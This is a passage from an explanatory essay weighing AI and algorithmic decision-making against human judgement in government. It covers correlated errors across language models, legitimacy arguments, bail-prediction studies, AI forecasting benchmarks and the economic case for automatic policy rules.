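Hong and Page's theorem is weak support for this conclusion. In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson pointed out an error in it and argued that the corrected version is trivial. Hong and Page assume that whenever one member of the population gets stuck, another can improve the answer, so a large enough random team will always find the best answer. The rival team is in effect made up of copies of the best individual, who is assumed to get stuck sometimes. The random team's victory follows almost directly from these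 assumptions. In 2019 Patrick Grim, Daniel Singer and colleagues showed that the best performers can win when the numbers in the problem follow more of a pattern, so that skill in one part of the problem carries over to another.

Hong and Page also assume that everybody agrees which answer is better, but people choosing a sea wall may disagree about that. Diverse groups may be good at proposing designs and at noticing that one of them would flood a fishing village without being any better at settling that disagreement. Landemore's point about choosing experts in advance does not depend on the theorem, so these criticisms do not affect it. It is a reason to consult widely, but it does not prove that a wide group will be right.

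### Shared errors among AI models

A government might try to get the benefits of diversity by asking many AI models each question and taking a vote. This helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes, and recent measurements show that they often make the same ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two language models both got a multiple-choice question wrong on one public leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 33% of the time. On a second leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

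Some of this agreement could arise because certain wrong answers appeal to everyone. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this across 38 models. They also measured how similar the models were by testing how well a compression program could shorten their texts together, since texts with common patterns compress better. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar. Even the least similar pairs shared more errors than expected by chance, and Tieman and Markou have not tested whether choosing dissimilar models improves a panel's answers.

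A test on Colombian law is closer to the work of a public agency. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but an agency without the answer key could not have known which model to believe. The vote included weak models, the worst of which scored 58%, so a vote among the strongest few might do better. A few questions were unfair because they referred to documents that the models did not have.

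Asking one model many times helps even less. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 models to estimate quantities that people can only guess at. Averaging 30 answers from the same model reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the errors had cancelled out on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. Combining answers from different models never beat the most accurate model. When copies of a model saw each other's answers and revised their own over three rounds, their disagreement shrank by 93%, but their shared error stayed the same. An official watching such a debate might mistake the growing consensus for evidence. The models were small and freely available, so the figures may not hold for the most capable systems.

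*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives a formula for the lowest error rate that a majority vote can approach, however many models take part. For models of equal accuracy a, whose errors have a common cause of strength ρ (from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones), it is

lowest error rate = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each model is right 80% of the time and ρ is 0.5, even an unlimited number of models will be wrong about 12% of the time. With independent errors the rate would fall to zero, and with identical errors it would stay at 20%. In practice the effective number of voters can be very small. *Hidden Clones* (2026) estimates that 17 models that answer questions about images behave like only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters.

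An agency that checks its models only two at a time may underestimate how often they all fail together. In Chen (2026), *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard calculation from the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% estimate is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems. Chen also found that, among models of similar quality, a varied panel did better than repeated use of a single model.

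Public decisions depend more on forecasts than on exam answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about real events. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. However, this measure exaggerates how alike the models are, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all of them. Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors. The human figure comes from other research and the models are now old, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

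Shared errors could also weaken human debate if citizens all consult the same few models. Spiro looked for this effect on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, and found no clear sign that users' forecasts had moved towards the models' errors after ChatGPT appeared. The test would probably have missed a small effect, and practised forecasters may be harder to influence than other people.

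A panel of today's models is therefore a poor substitute for a diverse public. But voters share errors too, and none of these researchers compared models with citizens on questions of policy. An agency also doesn't need diversity when it has enough past cases with known answers to identify the best model, as it did in the Colombian test. It cannot identify the best model for a pension reform whose effects will appear in thirty years, and in such decisions a mistake shared by every model would be hard to detect and expensive.

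### The right to a say

The argument from legitimacy starts from power rather than knowledge. Laws bind everyone, including people who think them wrong. Citizens disagree about what is just, and they tend to judge from their own position. The philosopher Thomas Christiano argued in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that if a few people settle these disagreements for everyone else, the others have good reason to think that their interests count for less. Giving everyone an equal say is a way to show publicly that their interests count equally.

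David Estlund, another American philosopher, accepts that some people know more about politics than others but denies that this entitles them to rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2008) he argues that power over others needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people will disagree about who the experts are. He also requires democratic procedures to do better than chance, because if fairness were all that mattered, a government could toss a coin. Cristina Lafont, in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), objects to requiring citizens to defer blindly to others, whether experts or a small assembly of randomly chosen citizens, because they may then have to obey laws that they cannot endorse on reflection. Her objection would apply at least as strongly to blind deference to a machine.

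Jason Brennan gives the most direct reply in *Against Democracy* (2016). According to his competence principle, it is presumptively unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property, or to seriously harm their prospects, through decisions made incompetently or in bad faith. He compares voters to a jury. If jurors ignored the evidence and convicted a defendant on a whim, nobody would think their equal votes made the verdict just. Brennan thinks an ignorant electorate wrongs citizens in a similar way, and he is willing to try systems that give more power to people who know more.

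The principle extends easily to machines. If a government can show that an AI system decides better than its ministers, ministers who ignore the system expose citizens to avoidable harm. This argument is serious when applied to decisions about individual cases. A housing office can compare the Brier scores of officials and a model over thousands of loans. If the model does much better, an applicant can fairly complain that the decision was left to an official's hunch.

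Brennan's competence principle is less persuasive for policy choices, because someone has to show that the system decides better. Brennan could answer that competence means using evidence well, which an observer can judge long before the results are known. But two competent analysts may still recommend different sea walls because they weigh errors differently, and the principle gives no reason to prefer either recommendation. It can justify excluding a careless decision-maker, but competence alone does not give anyone the right to choose other people's goals.

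Even some critics of democracy would not hand power to AI. Arandjelovic (2021), in *AI, Democracy, and the Importance of Asking the Right Questions*, wants to replace democracy with a mixed system, because he thinks most people lack the understanding that political decisions need and elected politicians must flatter them to keep their jobs. Yet he firmly rejects AI legislators, at least while AI is not sentient, because he thinks political decisions involve value judgements that nobody can reduce to formal rules. He cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. The theorem applies to parliaments as well, so it is an odd argument against machines in particular. Arandjelovic would also let citizens call a referendum to suspend the normal government, because he thinks no system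 is immune to human folly. This would keep Popper's safeguard, although he rejects most of the system that now provides it.

The physicist César Hidalgo proposed in 2018 that each citizen could have a software agent that votes on laws as they would. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* notes a growing body of work on how AI could improve or replace the institutions that combine people's opinions, and criticises it for strong, often unstated assumptions about how democracy works. One is that people already have opinions and the government only needs to collect them. *AI Has a Democracy Problem* objects that people form their preferences in the process of governing. A resident may have no view on a sea wall until a neighbour explains at a meeting that it would block access to the harbour. If preferences form this way, even a perfect record of people's opinions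 before a debate would not show how the debate would change them.

### Decisions that citizens cannot follow

In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher called government by algorithm "algocracy" and argued that it could threaten legitimacy even when it produces better decisions. In his view, a legitimate procedure must not only get good results but also allow the people it governs to understand it and take part in it. As algorithms become more complex, people are less able to do either. A government that relies on them may therefore make more accurate decisions that its citizens are less able to question. Danaher was not confident that resisting such systems, or adapting to them by improving human understanding, would work.

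Human institutions are often hard to follow too. Cabinets meet in private, and an official who refuses a permit may give a reason that had little to do with the decision. Engineers can make an automated system log every step, and they can test it on a thousand invented applicants who differ only in age, but nobody can test a minister that way. If accountability is meant to prevent the next mistake, correcting a system everywhere at once may achieve more than forcing one person to resign.

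These replies weaken Danaher's argument where officials can inspect and explain the system. But an explanation alone does not give anyone the power to object. Sorota writes that "a decision explained is still a decision imposed", and argues that people also want someone to recognise them as equals whose voice counts. A family told clearly why it lost its housing support still needs a way to argue that the rule is unfair, and someone with the authority to agree. Many legal systems provide a right of appeal for this purpose.

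Vague rules can leave room for debate about what the law should mean. A law that promises help to families in "exceptional hardship" lets a claimant argue that nobody had thought of a case like hers. A better forecast would not remove this uncertainty. *Deploying AI in Uncertain Environments* (Elliott, 2025) argues that public decisions sometimes need discretion and ambiguity, so removing them to suit an AI system can do harm. However, vague rules also make the treatment of similar families less consistent.

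Keeping a person in charge does not satisfy the demand for accountability if citizens have no power over that person. In the UAE, people cannot vote the federal government out of office, so a minister who overrules an AI adviser exercises human judgement without being accountable to an electorate. In a country with free elections, a parliament could let an automated system decide routine cases and still question the minister responsible, publish the rules and repeal them.

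## The objection that people face the same uncertainty

A minister who answers to voters cannot see further into the future than one who does not. Critics of the argument from uncertainty build on this point. If nobody can know before a loan is due for approval whether the borrower will fall ill, then the official who reads the file cannot know it either. Their objection runs as follows:

1. Irreducible uncertainty limits everyone who makes a decision, whether a person or a machine.
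2. A limit that applies equally to both is no reason to prefer either.
3. Uncertainty therefore favours people only if they cope with it better than machines do.
4. Where researchers have compared the two, people have usually coped no better, and often worse.

The housing example shows what coping worse means. The better forecaster there sorted households into two risk groups and got a Brier score (average squared error) of 0.15. Suppose nobody can do better with the available facts. An official sorts the households equally well, but on some days puts every risk ten points too high and on other days ten points too low. These swings have nothing to do with who repays, so they add 0.1², or 0.01, to the average squared error:

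official's score = 0.15 + 0.01 = 0.16

The forecaster who gave every household the same risk also scored 0.16, so the official's changes of mood cancelled out the benefit of what the official knew. A steadier forecaster would avoid 0.01 of the official's score, but nobody could remove the remaining 0.15.

Uncertainty limits people and automated systems equally only if both use the same information. An official who meets the applicant may learn something that is not in the file, so the objection depends on whether such knowledge makes up for people's other weaknesses.

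### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting matters such as whether a patient will recover or a prisoner will reoffend. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the evidence informally, while in statistical prediction a formula always gives the same answer for the same evidence. Meehl also distinguished gathering evidence from combining it. *Meehl's contribution to clinical versus statistical prediction*, by Grove and Lloyd, treats this distinction as crucial. For example, an expert can rate how anxious a patient seems, and a formula can then combine that rating with the other evidence.

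Meehl concluded that formulas were consistently better at combining evidence, and later research largely supports this. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, reviewed 136 studies and found that the formula almost always matched or beat the expert. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies and experts in 6% to 16%. In the remaining studies, roughly half, the two performed about equally well. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes a later passage in which Meehl put the experts' share at no more than 5%, slightly below the published range.

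The experts' experience made no difference to this pattern. The experts also did relatively worse when the evidence included a clinical interview, which counts against the view that an official will predict better after meeting the applicant. An interview can still serve other purposes, such as letting the applicant correct a mistake in the file.

Meehl made an exception for cases where a person knows a decisive fact that the formula leaves out. A formula might predict that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, as he does almost every week, but a colleague who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule it. Rare facts like this are the strongest argument for human judgement, because no formula can include them all. But people also overrule formulas because of facts that seem just as important and turn out not to matter, and the studies suggest that in most fields these mistakes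 cancel out the benefit of overruling correctly.

### Bail decisions

Most of those studies concerned doctors and psychologists, but bail decisions are closer to the work of the state. After an arrest in the United States, a judge often has to predict what the defendant would do if released, and so decide whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on past cases from New York City to make this prediction.

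Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%. Of those released, 56.3% failed to appear in court and police rearrested 62.7%. Failure rates this high make it unlikely that the judges had noticed something reassuring that the records left out, such as a supportive family in the courtroom. If they had, the people they released should have behaved much better than their records suggested.

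It is harder to prove that the algorithm would have done better overall, because if it would release someone whom a judge jailed, nobody can check whether that person would have returned for trial. Kleinberg and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones who heard similar cases. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 defendants out of 100 and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers have the algorithm choose ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. The lenient judge released the remaining 80, so the researchers know how they behaved and can compare them with the 80 whom the strict judge released.

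The strict judges drew their additional detainees from across the whole range of predicted risk instead of starting with the riskiest defendants. If they had followed the algorithm's ranking, they could have achieved the same reduction in crime while jailing only 48.2% as many additional people, or a 75.8% larger reduction while jailing the same number. However, the comparison cannot show what would happen if the algorithm released people whom even the lenient judges had jailed.

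Judges may also care about more than crime and missed court dates. A judge who releases a risky defendant because the defendant's children would otherwise go into care has not necessarily made a bad prediction. In an earlier version of the study, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) accepted that such tools are useful only if their designers are clear about which outcomes matter. But they also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions, and concluded that judges seemed to treat irrelevant details as informative, which different values would not explain.

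The missing outcomes also affect how people learn. A judge who jails a defendant, like the housing office that refuses a loan, never learns whether the decision was a mistake. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* warns that this may make decision-makers harsher, because they see only the mistakes that come from leniency. An algorithm trained on their records lacks the same outcomes, although its developers can measure how many are missing.

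### Inconsistent judges

In 1974 Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge gave 50 American federal judges the same files on a set of defendants and asked what sentences they would impose. In one extortion case, the answers ranged from three years in prison to twenty years plus a $65,000 fine. Some of this spread may reflect different value judgements about how severe punishment should be, rather than errors of prediction.

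That explanation fails when a judge is inconsistent over time. Mullainathan, one of the economists behind the bail study, writes that the same judge treats similar cases differently from one day to the next. Psychologists call this unwanted variation "noise", and it does the same damage as the official's changes of mood in the housing example. Noise is unfair even when it leaves the average sentence unchanged, because a defendant's freedom should not depend on the day of the hearing.

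A fixed formula has no noise. A system based on a language model may have some, because its answer can change with the wording of the question. But its operators can ask the same question many times and average the answers, which a court can't do with a judge.

### AI forecasters and superforecasters

Formulas need many similar past cases. A foreign ministry that wants to know whether a ceasefire will hold has few such cases, so until recently it had to ask people. The best people to ask are superforecasters, who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments.

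The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation, runs ForecastBench, a continuing test of how well AI systems forecast events. The institute's software generates half the questions, which concern data series such as share prices. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, where people bet on events or estimate their chances. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which often require judgement about novel, one-off events.

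"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The institute tested the assumption that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters and got p-values of 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the others. A p-value of 0.41 means luck alone would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time if there were no real difference. The results therefore show no clear winner, but a small difference could exist in either direction. The institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

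The institute also acknowledges that it last collected forecasts from superforecasters in July 2024 and has to estimate how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, makes this its main complaint in *Not So Fast* (2026). The forecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss their forecasts and revise them as news arrives. The company cites a randomised trial in which teams did better than individuals. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but Good Judgment objects that a similar design would have the same fault.

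Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times comparison of forecasts of US interest-rate decisions. The AI system did about as well as the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s and the AI's fell below 90% at one point. Rates were cut, but this is thin evidence that the superforecasters had better judgement, since someone who rashly rounds every 92% up to 100% will also be right most of the time. Good Judgment also has a commercial interest in the result, but its complaint about the old human baseline is still sound.

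### Copying the market

ForecastBench entrants could see the market's estimate for each market question, taken ten days before their forecasts were due. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined how many entrants improved on that estimate. An entrant who copied it would have scored 70.93 in August 2026, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 50 points. On the leaderboard, 204 of the 273 entries scored no higher.

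Dominus then ran a stricter test on 527 sets of forecasts, including many that are not on the leaderboard. It compared each with the market price on the day the forecasts were due, which was more accurate than the older price in the question. The market beat 442 of them by a statistically significant margin. Dominus found none that demonstrably beat the market after allowing for the few that would look good by luck in 527 tests.

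Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Their Brier scores were better than the market's by 0.022 and 0.017 respectively, and each result would be significant if it were the only one tested. Other people had singled out these two before the analysis, so it is reasonable to take the results seriously. But the superforecasters' figure is based on only 57 questions, all from one day in 2024.

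Weaker systems depended heavily on the market price. The median score of ForecastBench's own basic models was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, barely better than always answering 50%. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, found something similar when they gave models 3,000 questions from a prediction market with no price and no internet access. On recent events, four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, compared with 0.216 for a forecaster who gave every question the same average probability. This result shows how much a forecast can depend on its inputs, but it is weak evidence about what the best forecasting systems can do, because those systems search widely for information and the models tested are no longer the newest.

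A public agency needs to know where AI systems' forecasting skill comes from. Superforecasters also saw the market price, so the comparison with AI was fair in this respect. But no market exists for whether a particular town will need a new school, and a system that does well partly by adjusting other people's estimates may do worse when there are none to adjust. Results on ForecastBench's data questions offer some reassurance, because those questions have no market price and AI systems matched superforecasters on them as early as May.

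### The Metaculus Cup

A live contest avoids the problem of an old human baseline. The website Metaculus runs a seasonal cup in which people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time and can update their forecasts. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won it for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times. Other AI systems came second and fifth, ahead of nearly all the hundreds of entrants. One man in Texas built the winning system, and said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

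The people who enter the cup may not be the world's best forecasters. Good Judgment notes that Metaculus's paid experts beat AI systems by a large margin in all its quarterly comparisons. Those comparisons covered only the year to mid-2025, however, and AI has improved a great deal since. In Telling the Future (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen calls recent tournaments "more like exhibition results" than strict contests, but he had changed his mind about AI within a year and now considers it close to skilled people.

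Together, these results suggest that the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people on questions that events will settle within a few months. They do not show that AI is clearly better. Parity is enough for the objection, because the realistic alternative to an AI system is usually an ordinary official with little time. Governments rarely have superforecasters on hand. A team of them can take a week and charge more than $10,000 for one forecast, while an AI system can produce one in minutes for a few dollars.

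### Conditional and causal forecasts

Even a perfect score in these contests would not prove skill at policy. Most of the questions are about whether something will happen. A minister needs a conditional forecast of what will happen if the government adopts a policy, and a causal forecast of what will happen because of it. The blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates the difference with elections. Voters often turn against a government when the economy is bad, so an opposition victory may be a sign of a weak economy next year even if the opposition does nothing to weaken it.

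The same thing can happen with a policy. Suppose a government is considering a job programme and there are 1,000 equally likely futures, with a recession coming in 300 of them. Ministers see some of the signs, so they launch the programme in 80% of the futures with a recession and in 20% of the others. The programme cuts the chance of high unemployment by ten percentage points whether or not a recession is coming.

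| | Futures with the programme | High unemployment | Futures without it | High unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recession | 240 | 144 (60%) | 60 | 42 (70%) |
| No recession | 140 | 14 (10%) | 560 | 112 (20%) |
| Total | 380 | 158 (42%) | 620 | 154 (25%) |

A perfectly calibrated forecaster would say that the chance of high unemployment is 42% if the government launches the programme and 25% if it doesn't. Both conditional forecasts are correct, yet a minister who compared them would cancel a programme that works. The causal forecast asks what would happen if the government made the same choice in all 1,000 futures:

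with the programme: 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10% = 25%

without the programme: 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 20% = 35%

The conditional forecasts mislead because the government's decision is a clue that a recession is coming. To correct for this, a forecaster has to know about the recession and everything else that affects both the decision and the result. If an automated system made the decision, that would also change what forecasters could infer from the decision, so forecasts based on the habits of past ministers could be wrong.

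Few tests of these skills exist. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tried conditional questions on AI systems in about 2025, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions and seemed partly to misunderstand the task. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought that AI remained worse than top superforecasters in 2026, but they were still preparing a proper test.

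Causal forecasts are harder to test, because nobody can observe what would have happened under the other policy. Researchers at the institute are trying to get around this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players run a civilisation. They can repeatedly reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows. The game is much simpler than a country, but it might show how much accuracy a system loses when it moves from ordinary questions to causal ones. The experts also suggested building a causal forecast from many conditional ones. Ten yes-or-no factors, such as whether a recession has begun, produce 1,024 combinations to forecast, which is too many for a human team but not for an AI system. At least one company does something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works. The method would fail if it left out the factor that mattered.

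Many policies have effects over decades, and AI has almost no record of forecasting that far ahead. The cup covers four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks people still have an advantage over periods of years, though competent AI forecasters have not existed for long enough to check. According to Astral Codex Ten, leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, possibly because they rely on how often things happened in the past, which usually works well but may fail when a field changes quickly.

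This does not show that officials are good at conditional, causal or long-term forecasts. They can confuse a policy's effects with the reasons for adopting it as easily as an AI system can. A randomised trial, in which chance decides which towns get a programme first, helps both avoid this mistake. But the lack of tests means that a government cannot cite a forecasting contest as evidence that an AI system can identify which policy to choose.

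### When human judgement lowers accuracy

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, found that having an expert adjust an AI system's forecast, a natural compromise, can make the forecast worse. They asked AI models and people to predict which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding website Kickstarter would raise the most money. The models and people all worked from the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words, and the researchers published the predictions while the projects were still raising money, before anyone knew the results.

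Each model compared every pair of projects twice. The researchers divided the same comparisons among 346 managers, who judged three pairs each, and three investors with business degrees ranked all 30 projects on camera without any technology. The researchers then calculated the correlation between each predicted ranking and the real one, where 1 is a perfect match and guessing would average 0. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74. The investors scored between 0.04 and 0.45, and the managers' combined ranking scored 0.19. Combining the rankings of the best model and the best investor gave a score of 0.67, lower than the model alone, which the researchers call an "augmentation trap".

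The gap between the best model and the best investor could still be partly luck, since the p-value was 0.063. The managers also did better than their correlation suggests, because the five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much as the five most successful ones, compared with 50% for the best investor's five. They were poor at ordering mediocre projects but good at spotting the few that would attract most of the money. Which group forecast better depends on which mistakes matter, as it does for a hurricane or a loan.

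The setting favoured AI in some ways. An AI model wrote the summaries, which left out pictures, and the people could not question the founders or work with the models. Csaszar and colleagues accept that the result may not hold where information is richer, the time horizon is longer or the outcome depends on what the decision-maker does next, all of which are common in government.

### When combining forecasts helps

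A short piece of algebra shows when an official's judgement will improve a model's forecast. If someone takes the simple average of two forecasts, then

error of the average = average of the two errors − ¼ × (gap between the forecasts)²

where each error is a squared error. The average therefore beats the better forecaster only if the two disagree enough to make up for the weaker one's mistakes. Suppose a model has a Brier score of 0.15 and an official 0.17. The average of the two scores is 0.16, so combining them helps only if the squared gap between their forecasts is more than 0.04 on average, which means a typical gap of over 20 percentage points. If the official scores 0.20, the typical gap must be over 31 points.

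An agency can do better than a simple average by giving the weaker forecaster less weight. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) used 4,974 past questions that already had forecasts, mostly from markets and groups of people. The best of their four language models had a Brier score 24.94% worse than the existing forecasts. Yet when they used earlier results to set each source's weight, adding the models improved the existing forecasts by 3.35%. A weaker forecaster can help if it tends to disagree in the right direction when the existing forecast is wrong.

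The models helped most where few people had taken part. Their combined weight averaged 0.20 in the quarter of market and crowd questions with the fewest participants, compared with 0.03 in the quarter with the most. A large crowd may already have used most of the information a model could add. The models also contributed about twice as much when they were not given the existing forecast, because a forecaster who sees someone else's answer tends to move towards it and adds less new information. An agency that wants useful second opinions should therefore ask officials for their own estimate before showing them the system's.

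These gains are modest, and the evidence for them is incomplete. In a later set of 1,173 questions, the improvement was similar in size but could have been due to chance. The models were small and had no internet access. They made their forecasts after the events, though the researchers chose questions that came after the models' training data.

People and AI systems working together may improve forecasts more than combining their answers afterwards. In *AI-augmented predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) gave people an AI assistant to consult while forecasting. One version followed good forecasting practice, and another was designed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened before. Both made people's forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate than those of a control group, whose assistant was a less advanced model that gave no numerical predictions. Since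 even the overconfident assistant helped, the benefit cannot have come only from good forecasting practice. The experiment compared people who had different assistants, so it does not show that people with an assistant beat a good AI system working alone.

### What the objection refutes

The objection defeats any version of the argument that relies on officials' foresight. When there are many similar past cases, as in bail decisions, a statistical model often ranks people by risk more accurately than an experienced judge does. If a government keeps the judge's ranking, some people will spend months in jail unnecessarily, or others will become victims of crimes that the court could have prevented. A defender of human judgement has to account for these harms.

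Officials may still know things that no file contains, such as the professor's broken leg. That is a reason to ask them for facts, and perhaps to let them stop a decision based on an error. It doesn't follow that they should also weigh the facts.

The objection does not affect the second premise, that someone must choose which errors to risk. According to the bail study, a court using the algorithm's ranking could jail far fewer people for the same amount of crime, prevent more crime while jailing the same number, or choose something in between. No improvement in prediction would determine which option it should choose. Judges have no special claim to decide this alone, since a legislature could set the release rate.

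The objection is also weaker for policy choices than for case decisions. Its fourth step depends on forecasting scores, and neither AI systems nor ministers have any for policies with distant effects. Without those scores, no one can show which of them forecasts better, so a government needs a reason other than accuracy for giving the choice to an AI system or leaving it with ministers.

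## When uncertainty favours automatic rules

If nobody can show that they forecast a policy's distant effects well, a government can also choose policies that need few forecasts. Some economists therefore treat uncertainty as a reason for automatic rules rather than against them. They argue that because the future is unclear and decision-makers make mistakes, governments should bind themselves to simple rules that apply automatically. Such rules need no AI, and sometimes no computer, but they remove human judgement from individual cases.

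### Friedman on delayed effects

The American economist Milton Friedman made this argument about monetary policy, which central banks use to try to steady the economy. In *Monetary and fiscal framework for economic stability*, first published in 1948, he called for the monetary system to operate under the "rule of law" instead of the discretion of administrators. His later research with Anna Schwartz strengthened his case. *What Do We Know About Long and Variable Lags?* (2015) quotes their finding that, on average over 18 business cycles, growth in the money supply peaked about 16 months before business activity did, and that the delay varied. A central bank that acts against a boom may therefore slow the economy after a recession has begun. Friedman proposed increasing the money supply at the same rate every year, whatever the state of the economy.

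In 1953 he showed how well timed an active policy must be to do any good. Let σx be the typical size (standard deviation) of the swings in national income without the policy, σz the typical size of the policy's effects, and r the correlation between them, which is −1 if the policy always pushes exactly against the swings. Then

variance of income with the policy = σx² + σz² + 2 × r × σx × σz

If σx and σz are both 2 and r is −0.4, the variance is 4 + 4 − 3.2 = 4.8, compared with 4 if the central bank does nothing. The policy makes the economy less stable even though it pushes in the right direction more often than not.

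In a 1961 passage quoted by AIER, an American economics institute, Friedman also argued that politics and inertia make officials slow to reverse a wrong decision, and that they sometimes use monetary policy for other goals, such as holding down the interest on government bonds. An automatic rule produces mistakes too, but he expected them not to last as long.

### Brainard on smaller steps

Friedman's formula can favour a partial response over doing nothing. If the central bank in the example halves its response, so that σz is 1, the variance falls to 4 + 1 − 1.6 = 3.4, which is lower than with either a full response or none.

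Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, reached a similar result for a policymaker who is unsure how strongly a policy works. Suppose the policymaker wants to close a gap g with a policy of size x. Each unit of policy closes b of the gap on average, with a standard deviation of σ. Then

expected squared gap = (g − b × x)² + σ² × x²

and the best policy is x = g × b / (b² + σ²). If g is 4, b is 1 and σ is 0.5, a policymaker who ignores the uncertainty chooses 4, which leaves an expected squared gap of 4. The best choice is 3.2, which reduces it to 3.2. Doing nothing leaves 16.

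Alan Blinder, a former vice-chair of the US Federal Reserve, advised central bankers to work out the right response as if they were certain, "and then do less". Jerome Powell, as chair of the Federal Reserve, likened the principle to starting with a smaller dose of a medicine whose strength is unknown, according to the Banque de France. But *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999) reports that Blinder admitted the result is not robust. *Making Monetary Policy in an Uncertain World* (Reinhart, 2003) adds that many later studies found that caution is not always best. For example, if people start to expect high inflation and set wages accordingly, a small rise in interest rates now may make a much larger one necessary later.

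b and σ have to be estimated, and the estimates revised as evidence comes in. An official could do this using judgement, but so could a rule that adjusts. Evans and Honkapohja compared Friedman's rule of constant money growth with the best interest-rate policy, which a rule that responds to people's expectations can achieve. Friedman's rule did poorly in models with realistic numbers. This is evidence against a rigid rule, but not for leaving each decision to officials.

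### Kydland and Prescott on commitment

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, make a different argument for rules, which they note does not depend on ignorance of a policy's effects. Even a government that knows exactly what its policies will do and shares its citizens' goals can do harm by choosing what is best at each moment.

One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be better if nobody built houses. The government announces that it will not build dams to protect any houses built there. But people know that once the houses exist, protecting them will be the government's best choice. They therefore build houses, and the government builds the dams. A law against building on the plain would have prevented both the houses and the dams.

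Their main example is inflation, which, as in the Lucas critique, reduces unemployment only when it is higher than people expected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that

unemployment = 5 + 0.5 × (expected inflation − actual inflation)

and that the total harm to the public is inflation squared plus 16 times unemployment. The government can choose inflation of 0% or 4%.

| People expect | Government chooses | Unemployment | Harm |
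|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5% | 80 |
| 0% | 4% | 3% | 64 |
| 4% | 0% | 7% | 112 |
| 4% | 4% | 5% | 96 |

Whatever people expect, the government does less harm by choosing 4%. People realise this and expect 4%, so the harm is 96. If a rule prevented the government from choosing 4%, people would expect 0% and the harm would be 80.

Benjamin Friedman and Kenneth Kuttner (1996) objected that most countries had since brought inflation down without changing their monetary institutions. Governments may therefore be able to earn trust without a binding rule.

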